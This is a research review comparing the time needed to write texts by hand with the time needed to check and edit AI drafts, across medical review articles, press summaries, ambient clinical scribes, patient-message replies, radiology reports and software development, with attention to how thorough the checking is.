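The totals make AI look better at drafting than it was. Counting only the time spent on preparation, writing and fact-checking, AI produced a checked first draft faster on just one of the three topics. For Alzheimer's disease, a checked draft took 29 hours by hand, 16 with AI alone and 22 with AI assistance. For fractures, it took 32 hours by hand, 43 with AI alone and 49 with AI assistance. For COVID-19, it took 13 hours by hand and 43 with AI assistance.

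The AI-only article on fractures still took 50 fewer hours, 47 of which were saved because its author largely skipped the literature review and outline. Some of that work had to be done later. Of the 55 references in ChatGPT's draft, 43 were wrong, either because the source didn't exist or because it didn't match the sentence. The author replaced them and added many more, so people had found over 90% of the references in the final article. The 66 hours of editing presumably include this work.

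The COVID-19 team gave up on its AI-only draft after 28 hours of fact-checking, or about 40 hours including preparation and drafting. In that draft, 80 of the 113 references were wrong, and the model had no information published after September 2021, which ruled out most of the literature on the subject. The team would have had to supply the papers itself, and the article would then have been much the same as the AI-assisted one. Finding out that an abstract is bad takes much less time.

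Bad drafts were also slower to check. Dividing the fact-checking time by the number of references gives about 30 minutes per reference for the AI-only draft on fractures and 2.5 for the AI-assisted one. For Alzheimer's disease the figures are 12 and 6 minutes, and for COVID-19 they are 15 and 7. These figures are rough, since the checkers looked at more than references. But the direction makes sense, because establishing that a paper doesn't exist takes much longer than looking up a claim in a paper one already has. Authors checking an abstract against their own paper always have the right source, so the AI-assisted figures are the better guide for them.

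The AI-assisted articles are harder to judge because each team counted the full literature review from the human version in their time. Nazzal and colleagues argue that someone working only on the AI-assisted article could have skimmed those papers and saved many hours. They also write that the human article took over 35 hours longer than either AI version, although their table shows a gap of about three hours for the AI-assisted one. Skimming would save time, but it would also leave the checker knowing less about the papers, and someone had to catch the 24 wrong citations among the 176 in the AI-assisted draft.

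Prompting for an article took far longer than it would for an abstract. The fracture team sent ChatGPT 648 queries and spent 33 hours writing the AI-assisted article, slightly longer than the human version took. Margetts and colleagues sent only 100 queries and needed nine hours.

The teams also had to rewrite passages that ChatGPT had copied, a job that people writing without AI mostly don't have. When ChatGPT had the source papers, it often reproduced their wording. Plagiarism software matched between 25% and 39% of the AI-assisted first drafts to existing texts, compared with between 2% and 10% of the human first drafts. Copying is much less of a problem for a researcher whose abstract repeats a phrase from their own paper.

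The disagreement may be mainly because different people wrote the different versions. A faculty member who knew the field drafted the AI-only article on Alzheimer's disease, the fastest of the group's eight finished articles, while medical students drafted the other two on that topic. For COVID-19, by contrast, an experienced postdoctoral researcher drafted the human version, and a medical student with one previous first-author paper drafted the AI-assisted one. The AI-assisted article then took 128 hours to edit, compared with 54 for the human version.

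The student's inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because the AI draft also had serious faults. According to Awosanya and colleagues, ChatGPT made broad statements without supporting facts and left out how the studies had been done. It also misreported the result of one animal study that disagreed with the others, so that they all appeared to agree. With only one article per topic and method, we can't separate the writer's effect from the AI's. The fairest comparison is probably between the two Alzheimer's articles by medical students, where AI assistance saved 13 of 78 hours, or 17%.

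### The Science press team

The press office of the journal *Science* tested ChatGPT for about a year and decided against using it. Each week its SciPak team summarises new papers for reporters in 250 to 350 words. The test covered about 64 papers, and ChatGPT Plus wrote three summaries of each, using three different prompts. The writer of the team's own summary then judged the AI versions. *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (Eisenstadt, 2025), the team's published account, concludes that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

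Abigail Eisenstadt, who ran the test, explained the result in a podcast with Fogarty, *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. The writers scored the summaries on how compelling they were and how well they would fit among the office's own, and the averages fell between two and three out of five. Eisenstadt wouldn't dismiss such drafts outright, but she said they needed so much editing that she "would not bother with" it.

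She made a similar point about checking in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*. ChatGPT did well on review articles, where a human author had already interpreted the research, but she would want to check even those so thoroughly that she doubted it would be worth the effort. In one of her examples, a study had found a correlation between childhood body mass index and schizophrenia, and ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". An editor who hadn't read the paper would have to read its methods section to discover that the study couldn't support a claim about causes.

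This is a professional judgement. Nobody edited the summaries up to the office's standard, so nobody knows whether that would have taken longer than writing new ones. The writers were also comparing ChatGPT's work with their own, and Eisenstadt acknowledges that they had biases. But they knew the papers unusually well, because they had just summarised them. If ChatGPT had written the first draft, they would have had to read each paper before checking the draft, and reading is a large part of the work of writing a summary. An author checking an abstract of their own paper already knows the paper, so Eisenstadt's pessimism applies less to them.

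The prompts were simple and didn't include examples of the office's own summaries. The test also ended before the team could try any reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A press officer today would get better drafts with little effort.

### What newer models change

No controlled study seems to have compared writing a summary with editing one drafted by a model from 2025 or 2026. Better models should certainly reduce correction time. A current model can search for recent papers, so it can avoid the date problem that caused the AI-only article on COVID-19 to fail. A draft with three small errors also takes less time to fix than one with the wrong conclusion.

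As drafts improve, checking time should fall much less than editing time. In the AI-assisted draft on fractures, 86% of the citations were right, but someone still had to go through all 176 to find the 24 that weren't. If ChatGPT had got only two wrong, a careful checker would have needed nearly as long, because correct and incorrect citations look the same until somebody opens the source. Checking therefore takes up a growing share of the total time, and most of the remaining time savings depend on how thoroughly people check.

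Recent claims of very large time savings often leave out the time spent checking. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) examines the preparation of documents for the agencies that approve medicines. A tool called AutoIND drafted summaries for two applications to begin testing a new drug in people. The drafts took 3.7 and 2.6 hours, compared with about 100 hours each by hand, a reduction of around 97%. The 100 hours are an estimate from past projects. The AutoIND times cover only the work up to the first complete draft, so they exclude a reviewer's check against the source material, which ran to 18,870 pages for the first application.

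*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) included checking and rewriting in the work it measured. Thirteen climate scientists used Google's Gemini models to produce a report of about 8,000 words on whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. Gemini wrote the outline and the first draft, and the scientists revised them over five weeks. They spent 46 hours and 33 minutes logged in to the system, and they estimated that the same job would normally take 100 to 200 hours.

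The study had no control group, so the estimated saving depends on how long the scientists, who were also its co-authors, guessed the work would have taken without AI. Their guesses aren't very consistent. In a survey, 31% of them said that AI had made the work more than ten times as fast, which would put the time without AI above 465 hours. The 46 hours may also be too low, because the system didn't record work done elsewhere. The sections cited 79 papers in total, which would leave 35 minutes for each even if the scientists had spent all their logged-in time reading. They must have known some of the papers already, read them at other times, or relied on Gemini's account of them.

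The scientists kept almost all of Gemini's points in some form, but 58% of the sentences in the final report had no counterpart in its draft. In the two most important corrections, they contradicted a claim of "full scientific consensus" that the currents are weakening, and lowered the confidence that humans are responsible from medium to low. Corrections like these take someone who knows the evidence well enough to disagree with a confidently worded draft.

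## Do clinicians save time by checking AI notes of their own consultations?

Clinicians usually save time by checking AI notes of their own consultations, but not much. In one randomised trial, doctors with one ambient scribe saved 23 seconds per note compared with doctors who had none, while doctors with another scribe saved no detectable time. In a second trial, the saving was about 20 minutes a day. Most studies that report savings of 40% or 50% relied on estimates of how long the notes would have taken to write. None of this research shows how much of the saving comes from good drafts and how much from hasty checking.

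Ambient scribes, which draft notes of consultations for clinicians to check and sign, are the largest real test of self-verification. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) reports that clinicians at Kaiser Permanente, an American health care group, used them in about 2.5 million consultations in roughly a year. The doctor remembers the source better than the researcher with the abstract does, because the consultation ended minutes or hours ago, not months. But the doctor often has no record of the consultation to check the note against, while the researcher can still open the paper.

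### From recording to signature

Once the patient has agreed, the doctor starts the scribe, often on a phone. The software transcribes the conversation and identifies who is speaking, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) studied a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built and uses. Its draft is usually ready 10 to 30 seconds after the consultation. The doctor reads and edits the draft, then copies it into the patient's record.

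Other hospitals have automated the copying. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that at Stanford the draft fills the history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan sections of the note within minutes. Another section attests that a clinician has reviewed the text. In Sweden, clinicians can't transfer a note to the record until a mandatory review period has passed, according to Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*.

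Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, advise clinicians to verify medications, doses, allergies, negations, left and right, and the assessment and plan before they sign. Clinicians have to do much of this from memory, because the Singapore and Swedish scribes don't store the audio and a transcript would take too long to read. Consultations in Singapore averaged about 11 minutes, which at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute could produce a 1,650-word transcript that takes seven minutes to read. Doctors there spent 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation without the scribe, so checking every note against a full transcript would take longer than writing the note themselves.

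### Two randomised trials

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to a control group that worked as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered about 72,000 consultations. Software logs recorded how long the physicians spent in each note.

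UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note in the Nabla group fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. In the control group it fell by 18 seconds, from 4 minutes 22 to 4 minutes 4. The raw difference between the groups is therefore 23 seconds a note, rather than the 41 that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to Nabla.

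In the published results, Nabla reduced time per note by an estimated 9.5% relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. The estimate for DAX is a 1.7% reduction, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, also compares the two directly, and the difference of 7.8% is only just significant, so this isn't strong evidence that Nabla is the better product.

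These averages cover all of a physician's visits, including the many without a scribe. Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla did not affect the other notes, it saved roughly 78 seconds on each note it drafted. That saving may not extend to the remaining visits, because physicians could choose when to use the scribe and presumably chose the visits that suited it.

UCLA Health's announcement is also an AI-assisted summary that experts checked. Claude helped draft it, and the trial's authors and the press staff reviewed and edited it. It describes the Nabla group's reduction as "9.5% larger than the control arm", but that reduction was 41 seconds, more than twice the control arm's 18. The 9.5% figure is the fall in note time relative to the control group. Nobody outside UCLA can tell whether Claude or a person wrote the sentence, but the trial's authors did not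 correct it when they reviewed the announcement.

The other trial, Afshar and Baumann's *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin a scribe made by Abridge. They were randomly assigned to start using it in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison. According to Haimovich and Fazel, the scribe reduced time spent on notes by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, with a confidence interval from 10 to 33 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme observations, the saving was still about 20 minutes, but an apparent reduction in after-hours work did not hold up.

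A physician who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes a day at UCLA's average of 23 seconds per note. Much of the gap between UCLA and Wisconsin probably comes from how often people used the scribes, since the median use in Wisconsin was 71%. Practitioners could join the Wisconsin study only if they were willing to use the tool.

In a third trial, at Duke University, 160 clinicians tried two ambient scribes in turn, and one saved about three minutes a day more than the other (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*). The trial had no group without a scribe.

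### Five health systems

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got an AI scribe, and compared the change in the adopters' times with the change among their colleagues over the same months. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation, a reduction of 10%. That is one minute per visit if each visit lasts half an hour.

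Total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so some of the time saved on notes seems to have gone to other work there. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have used it to answer messages, look at test results or review documentation for accuracy. If they were reviewing documentation, the 16 minutes saved on notes doesn't account for all the time spent checking. Work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly, and adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

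At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those who expected to benefit were probably more likely to sign up. But the study counted everyone with access as an adopter, however little they used it. Only about a third used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and this group saved 27 minutes, or roughly 16% of their documentation time. Heavy use may produce larger savings, or clinicians may keep using a scribe because it saves them time.

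The saving also depends on the kind of work. Primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes and surgical specialists saved seven. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology*, the reductions came mainly in shorter visits, and few clinicians took up the tool.

Such savings add up across a large organisation. Ekstrom cites a report that more than 7,000 physicians at Kaiser Permanente saved nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks. That is about 14 minutes a week per physician.

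### Measured and estimated times

Logs can overstate the time spent on a note, because a doctor may leave it open while doing something else. Tan and colleagues avoided this by having an observer sit in on 169 consultations by nine experienced users of the scribe. Documentation took 5.3 minutes per patient without the scribe and 4.5 with it, a saving of 15%. The 4.5 minutes include waiting for the draft, reviewing it, editing it and copying it across. Total time per patient did not change significantly. The clinicians chose which sessions to do with the scribe, although the researchers asked them to pick similar ones.

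Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine family doctors in Toronto working with and without an AI scribe, while members of the research team played the patients. Their headline result is a 69% reduction in documentation time, but they counted only typing, handwriting and pasting, not reading the draft. The time from the end of the conversation to a finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209, including 29 spent waiting for the draft, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Without the scribe, the doctors had done more than half of their typing while the patient was talking to them. The whole encounter took 923 seconds without the scribe and 861 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

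The study closest to the simple time test covers one hand surgeon. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, Doss, Aryee and colleagues (2026) recorded 68 new-patient visits and, for each one, timed the surgeon both writing a note and editing a GPT-3.5 draft. Writing took 81 seconds on average and editing took 55, a saving of 32%.

The surgeon always wrote the note first and edited the AI draft later that day, so editing may have been quicker because the surgeon had already put the case into words. The editing time of 55 seconds also excludes the 48 seconds the software took to produce each draft. A surgeon who waited for the draft would have needed 103 seconds, longer than writing the note took. Scribes that prepare the draft while the doctor does something else avoid this problem. The surgeon also had to say the examination findings aloud for the recording, which was not the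 usual practice.

Arens, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, report a larger saving, but they estimated the writing time instead of measuring it. Four eye doctors in Freiburg corrected 69 AI-written summaries from medical letters, taking an average of 54 seconds per summary. To estimate the writing time, the researchers divided the length of the original human summary by the doctor's typing speed, which gave 110 seconds.

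The AI summaries averaged 330 characters, or 352 after correction, against 501 for the human ones. Typing 352 characters at the same speed would take about 77 seconds, so the saving falls from 55 seconds to 23 when the texts are equally long. This estimate leaves out the time a doctor spends thinking while writing, which would make the true saving larger. The fastest correction took 0.77 seconds, which is too short to read a summary, so that doctor had presumably read it before timing began, and the reading wasn't counted. The doctors were also working from old, anonymised letters, so they were checking as fellow experts rather than reviewing their own consultations.

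*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) estimates writing and checking times for 248 notes at an emergency department in Melbourne, rather than measuring them. Typing the notes at 52 words a minute would take 17.4 hours, while generating the AI drafts, reading them once at 238 words a minute and typing the changes would take 10.3 hours. The second figure assumes that each doctor read every word of the draft and never paused to consider whether it was true.

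For the Swedish figures, Sanmark and colleagues asked 177 regular users to recall how long a typical note took before and after they got the scribe. The recalled averages were 6.7 minutes before and 4.7 minutes after. The survey did not include people who had stopped using the tool, and some of the authors work for the company that makes it.

| Study | Saving | Basis for the time without AI |
|---|---|---|
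| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | 9.5% | Software logs, with a randomised control group |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 10% | Software logs, with colleagues as the comparison |
| Tan and colleagues | 15% | Observers in the room |
| Sanmark and colleagues | 29% | Users' memory |
| Doss and colleagues | 32% | Timing of one surgeon |
| Akhlaghi and colleagues | 41% | Average typing speed |
| Arens and colleagues | 50% | Each doctor's typing speed |

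The savings tend to be larger where the measurement is weaker, though this is partly because the first two rows include visits without a scribe. The heavy users in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues saved about 16%, close to what the observers in Singapore recorded. About 15% therefore seems a reasonable but loose estimate of the time a regular user saves on notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for a time benefit as low-certainty, and its interval includes both a large saving and a loss.

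### What physicians found in 356 drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* provides the best evidence on what doctors notice in drafts about their own patients. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, 31 physicians rated 356 drafts, typically about four hours after the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented statements in 11.5%, and details from the conversation that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Some drafts had more than one of these problems. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

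The physicians noticed no errors in about two-thirds of the drafts. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a doctor who used the scribe for 20 patients a day would get about one such draft daily.

The drafts may have contained more errors than the physicians found. Physicians used a form to report whether the draft left out anything they would have included without AI. Only the physician who held the consultation can judge that, but one who has forgotten a detail by the afternoon won't notice that the note omits it. The physicians were also volunteers, and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for.

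The Melbourne study suggests that omissions can be far more common with a different tool. A typical draft had 168 words, and doctors added a median of 50. The researchers used a language model to match the 872 additions to the transcripts by meaning, and found that 83% contained information that was in the transcript but missing from the draft.

### Good drafts or quick checks?

A doctor can finish a note sooner because the draft is good or because the check is superficial, and the logs look the same in both cases. Ekstrom examined six evaluations of AI scribes in everyday practice and found none that systematically compared how faithfully AI and human notes record the patient's story. Doctors may be prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. Researchers have studied this bias with software that recommends diagnoses or treatments,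 but Ekstrom calls its effect on AI-written notes an open empirical question.

Some evidence suggests that doctors read the drafts. In the Davis pilot, they left only 15% of notes unedited, although physicians noticed nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the rated drafts, so they must have changed many notes that contained no dangerous error. The doctors in Toronto spent about three minutes on each note after the draft appeared, long enough to read it more than once, but they knew that four cameras were recording them. In the UCLA trial, physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so they were catching at least some.

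In the Swedish data, the median editing time was 93 seconds and didn't fall significantly as clinicians gained experience. The software measured only the time from the first change to the last, so it missed any reading before the first change and recorded zero for a note that a doctor read carefully and left alone. Sanmark and colleagues excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded editing from their main analysis. Clinicians may have edited some of these notes later in the record system or thrown them away, and may have accepted others without reading them. The stable median doesn't rule out growing carelessness, because it leaves out clinicians who stopped checking altogether.

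Some evidence also suggests that quicker notes are no worse. In Wisconsin, notes written with the scribe scored 6.9 out of 10 for how well they supported the billed diagnoses, compared with 5.9 for notes written without it. That is useful to a hospital, but a note that supports the right diagnosis can still contain other errors, such as a wrong dose.

Akhlaghi and colleagues in Melbourne collected the transcript, the AI draft and the final note for all 248 patients, and used them to count what doctors had changed. Someone could run a better test by searching the same files for errors that the doctors had left in. Comparing those errors with the time spent on each note would show whether the fastest doctors had the best drafts or just accepted more errors.

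### Wellbeing

Doctors report feeling better with a scribe even when it saves them no time. In the UCLA trial, DAX had no detectable effect on the time spent on notes, yet its users' task load fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale relative to the control group. Nabla's users, who did save time, reported a fall of 32. Scores on a broader questionnaire about burnout and the working environment improved by similar amounts for users of both scribes. Chowdhury and colleagues found that burnout fell with both scribes at Duke, while after-hours work hardly changed.

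In the Wisconsin trial, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, and a summary of the trial by Rethinking Clinical Trials reports a 20% overall reduction in burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports a fall from 52% to 39% after 30 days at several centres, but it had no control group. All these figures come from surveys of people who knew they had the new tool, many of whom had volunteered to try it.

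Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". A more likely explanation is that doctors no longer have to type while they listen. In Singapore, doctors looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it. By contrast, the medical writers in the study by McMinn and colleagues found that ChatGPT saved them time but little effort.

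## Where else has checking been timed against doing the work?

Researchers have timed people working from AI drafts in patient messaging, radiology, programming and other office jobs. The results ranged from 24% less time for radiologists to 19% more for programmers. Much of the difference depends on how often the draft is usable, how easy it is to compare with its source, and whether people can ignore a bad draft without reading it.

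### How often a draft has to be usable

The formula behind the GDPval figures shows how good drafts must be before it pays to ask for them. When an expert reviews each draft and redoes the unsatisfactory ones by hand, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the review time, *H* is the time the task takes by hand, and *w* is the share of drafts that satisfy the expert. Patwardhan and colleagues put *H* at 404 minutes, based on the experts' own reports, and *R* at 109.

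Asking for a draft saves time only if *w*, the share of drafts that are usable, is larger than (*M* + *R*) / *H*. With GPT-5, *M* is 4.5 minutes and the expert's threshold is 28%. For the researcher who needs an hour to write an abstract and 15 minutes to check one, the threshold is about 25%.

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the speed of four OpenAI models relative to an expert working alone. They counted a draft as usable if graders preferred it to a human expert's work.

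| Model | Usable drafts | Speed with one attempt | Speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is well below the threshold. An expert who tried it once would take about 15% longer than one who didn't use it, and an expert who kept asking until a draft was good enough would take more than twice as long. Repeated attempts help with GPT-5, but the calculation assumes that each new draft is as likely to succeed as the first. Patwardhan and colleagues think this underestimates the models, because the expert would improve the prompt and get quicker at reviewing. It may also overestimate them, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

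Many of the drafts that failed this test were still good enough to use. Other experts most often rated the losing GPT-5 drafts "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only those drafts needed redoing, at most 18% of tasks would have to be done by hand. The average time would fall to about 185 minutes, making the work 2.2 times as fast as working alone.

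Today's models are much stronger than GPT-5, so more of their drafts must be usable, but review time limits how much this can help. If the other figures stayed the same, the expert would work 1.7 times as fast with 70% of drafts usable, 2.6 times as fast with 90%, and 3.6 times as fast with a model that never failed. Going beyond that would require a quicker review, and the formula doesn't account for errors that a quicker review would miss.

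The same limit applies to money. An average task costs $361 in an expert's wages and a review costs $86, so reviewing even a perfect, free draft would cost nearly a quarter as much as doing the work.

AI drafts of an abstract should be better than AI drafts for the average GDPval task, since the models did best on tasks that take under two hours. But a short task also leaves less time to save, which has been a problem with drafted replies to patients.

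### Drafted replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals use a language model to draft the replies. The meta-analysis *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies of clinical writing that included the time spent editing. Sixteen found that AI reduced the time, and the exception was a study of replies to patients. Most of the studies of ambient scribes also found a reduction.

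*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the University of California, San Diego. Fifty-two physicians volunteered in 2023, and the researchers randomly assigned them to get AI drafts immediately or after three weeks. Seventy other physicians, who got no drafts, served as an additional comparison group. Each draft appeared with the patient's message, and the physician could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

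Across 10,679 replies, the drafts led physicians to spend 22% more time reading before they began to answer. They spent 6% less time writing, a difference that could easily be chance, and their replies were 18% longer. Before the trial, these physicians typically read a message in about 26 seconds and answered it in 70, so the drafts added roughly six seconds of reading and saved about four seconds of writing.

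Six seconds isn't long enough to read most drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues print one of 103 words, which would take about 26 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Physicians probably skimmed or skipped many of the drafts. The 103-word draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening pleasantry about the patient's knee and replaced the advice, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless there had been an injury.

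The GDPval threshold suggests why the drafts didn't help. If a draft takes 26 seconds to read and a reply takes 70 seconds to write, reading every draft saves time only if more than 37% are usable. Clinicians have used far fewer than that. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that 162 clinicians in a five-week Stanford pilot started from the draft an average of 20% of the time when one was available. Even the drafts that clinicians use usually need editing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers one hospital deployment in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits.

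In the Stanford pilot, reading and writing times didn't change significantly, but the clinicians who answered surveys rated their task load at 47 out of 100 afterward, down from 61 before. The pilot had no control group, and fewer than half of the clinicians answered both surveys. Doctors with ambient scribes have also reported feeling better without saving time.

Being free to ignore a draft limits the damage it can do, but people often have to read at least some of it before they can decide. A New York University study estimated the effect on response times from more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024, when the use of drafts rose from 12% to about 20%. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, clinicians who used a draft responded about 20 seconds, or 7%, faster. They presumably chose the better drafts and the easier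 messages, so the saving wouldn't apply to every message.

The researchers also estimated that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message, though they couldn't tell for certain whether clinicians read the drafts they didn't use. In San Diego, where reading a message took 26 seconds, a review would add about 35 seconds. A clinician who read five drafts and used one would then spend 140 seconds on the four rejected drafts to save 20 seconds on the fifth. This calculation mixes figures from two hospitals, but the gap is so wide that more exact numbers probably wouldn't reverse it. The New York researchers suggest generating drafts only for the kinds of messages where clinicians tend to use them.

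### The Dartmouth study

In July 2026 a much larger study seemed to provide decisive evidence against AI drafts. Dartmouth's press statement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warned that correcting the drafts could take doctors longer than writing the replies themselves. It said the researchers had analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors.

Nobody edited a draft or timed any editing for the conference paper *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). Its 146,000 conversations, from 2020 to 2024, each consist of a patient's message and the reply a clinician sent. About 144,000 of them served as training data, and the researchers tested the models on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. The hospital system doesn't allow the study's models to draft answers to live messages.

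Seegmiller and colleagues inferred the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written. A second language model searched each draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Content found only in the reply counted as something the clinician would have to add, and content found only in the draft as something to delete. On the set of 100 messages, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 43% of what the clinician had written, but only 20% of its draft matched anything in the clinician's reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine such figures into a single score, which was 0.26 for Gemini, and interpret it as a 26% reduction in editing.

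They also scored clinicians' replies as if they were drafts for one another, and the average was only 0.24. A low score therefore doesn't mean a draft is bad, because two competent clinicians often write different replies to the same message. A clinician who sees a good draft also has no reason to turn it into the reply they would have written from scratch, so real editing would probably be lighter than the score implies.

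A more serious difference is that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2%. In one example from the press statement, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might take some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A draft like that is hard to fix by editing, because the clinician has to work out the right answer and then write it. A summary is easier in this respect because everything that belongs in it is already in the source.

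Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses in the press statement that a clinician who has to edit 75% of a message may be slower than one who starts from scratch. He thinks that share needs to fall below 30% before drafts help substantially. The Dartmouth team plans to measure actual editing time.

Better models seem to reduce the editing. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses Generated by Epic*) had six clinicians rate how much effort it would take to edit draft replies to 51 messages from cancer patients, without knowing where each draft came from. Drafts from Epic, a medical records software company, averaged 2.38 on a four-point scale. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 1.4. Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time, and a clinician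 still has to read a good draft before sending it.

### Radiology reports and translations

A radiologist has to study the scan with or without a draft, so checking the draft against the scan adds relatively little work. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested this with 20 chest CT scans. One qualified radiologist and two trainees each reported on all 20, half with an AI draft and half with the standard template. The template describes a normal chest, and the reader changes it wherever the scan shows something else.

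The median time from opening the case to signing the report fell 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. The template is a demanding comparison because it gives the radiologist a normal report to edit, which takes less typing than starting from a blank page.

An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors. The faster reports, which began with an AI draft, averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.38 for the others (about eight errors in 30 reports against eleven in 29). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with so few errors, a moderate increase in risk could have gone unnoticed.

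The drafts may also have been better than those a hospital would get. GPT-4 made them by putting the findings from the original human reports into the template, and no AI system looked at the scans. The researchers then had GPT-4 insert one to three errors in half of the cases, which left the other half about as accurate as the original reports. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong, so readers could see at once where the draft departed from a normal report.

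Most of the saving came from one reader, whose average time fell from 717 seconds to 398 with drafts. The second reader's average fell from 361 to 322. The third reader's average rose from 947 to 1,015, although the median fell slightly. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company, and one of them co-founded it.

In *post-editing*, translators correct a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. They too have the source in front of them, usually with each original sentence beside its draft translation. Post-editing is usually faster than translating, though not always.

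Translators can also reject a bad draft quickly, because a sentence takes only a few seconds to read. An expert who rejects a GDPval draft has lost nearly two hours. Someone checking an abstract can save time by working sentence by sentence, replacing the bad ones and keeping the rest, but will still have to go through the whole paper to find omissions.

### Programmers on their own projects

A programmer who has maintained a project for years knows it about as well as a researcher knows their own paper, so METR's experiment with such programmers is one of the closest parallels to self-verification, even though they were writing new code rather than summaries. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers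 listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

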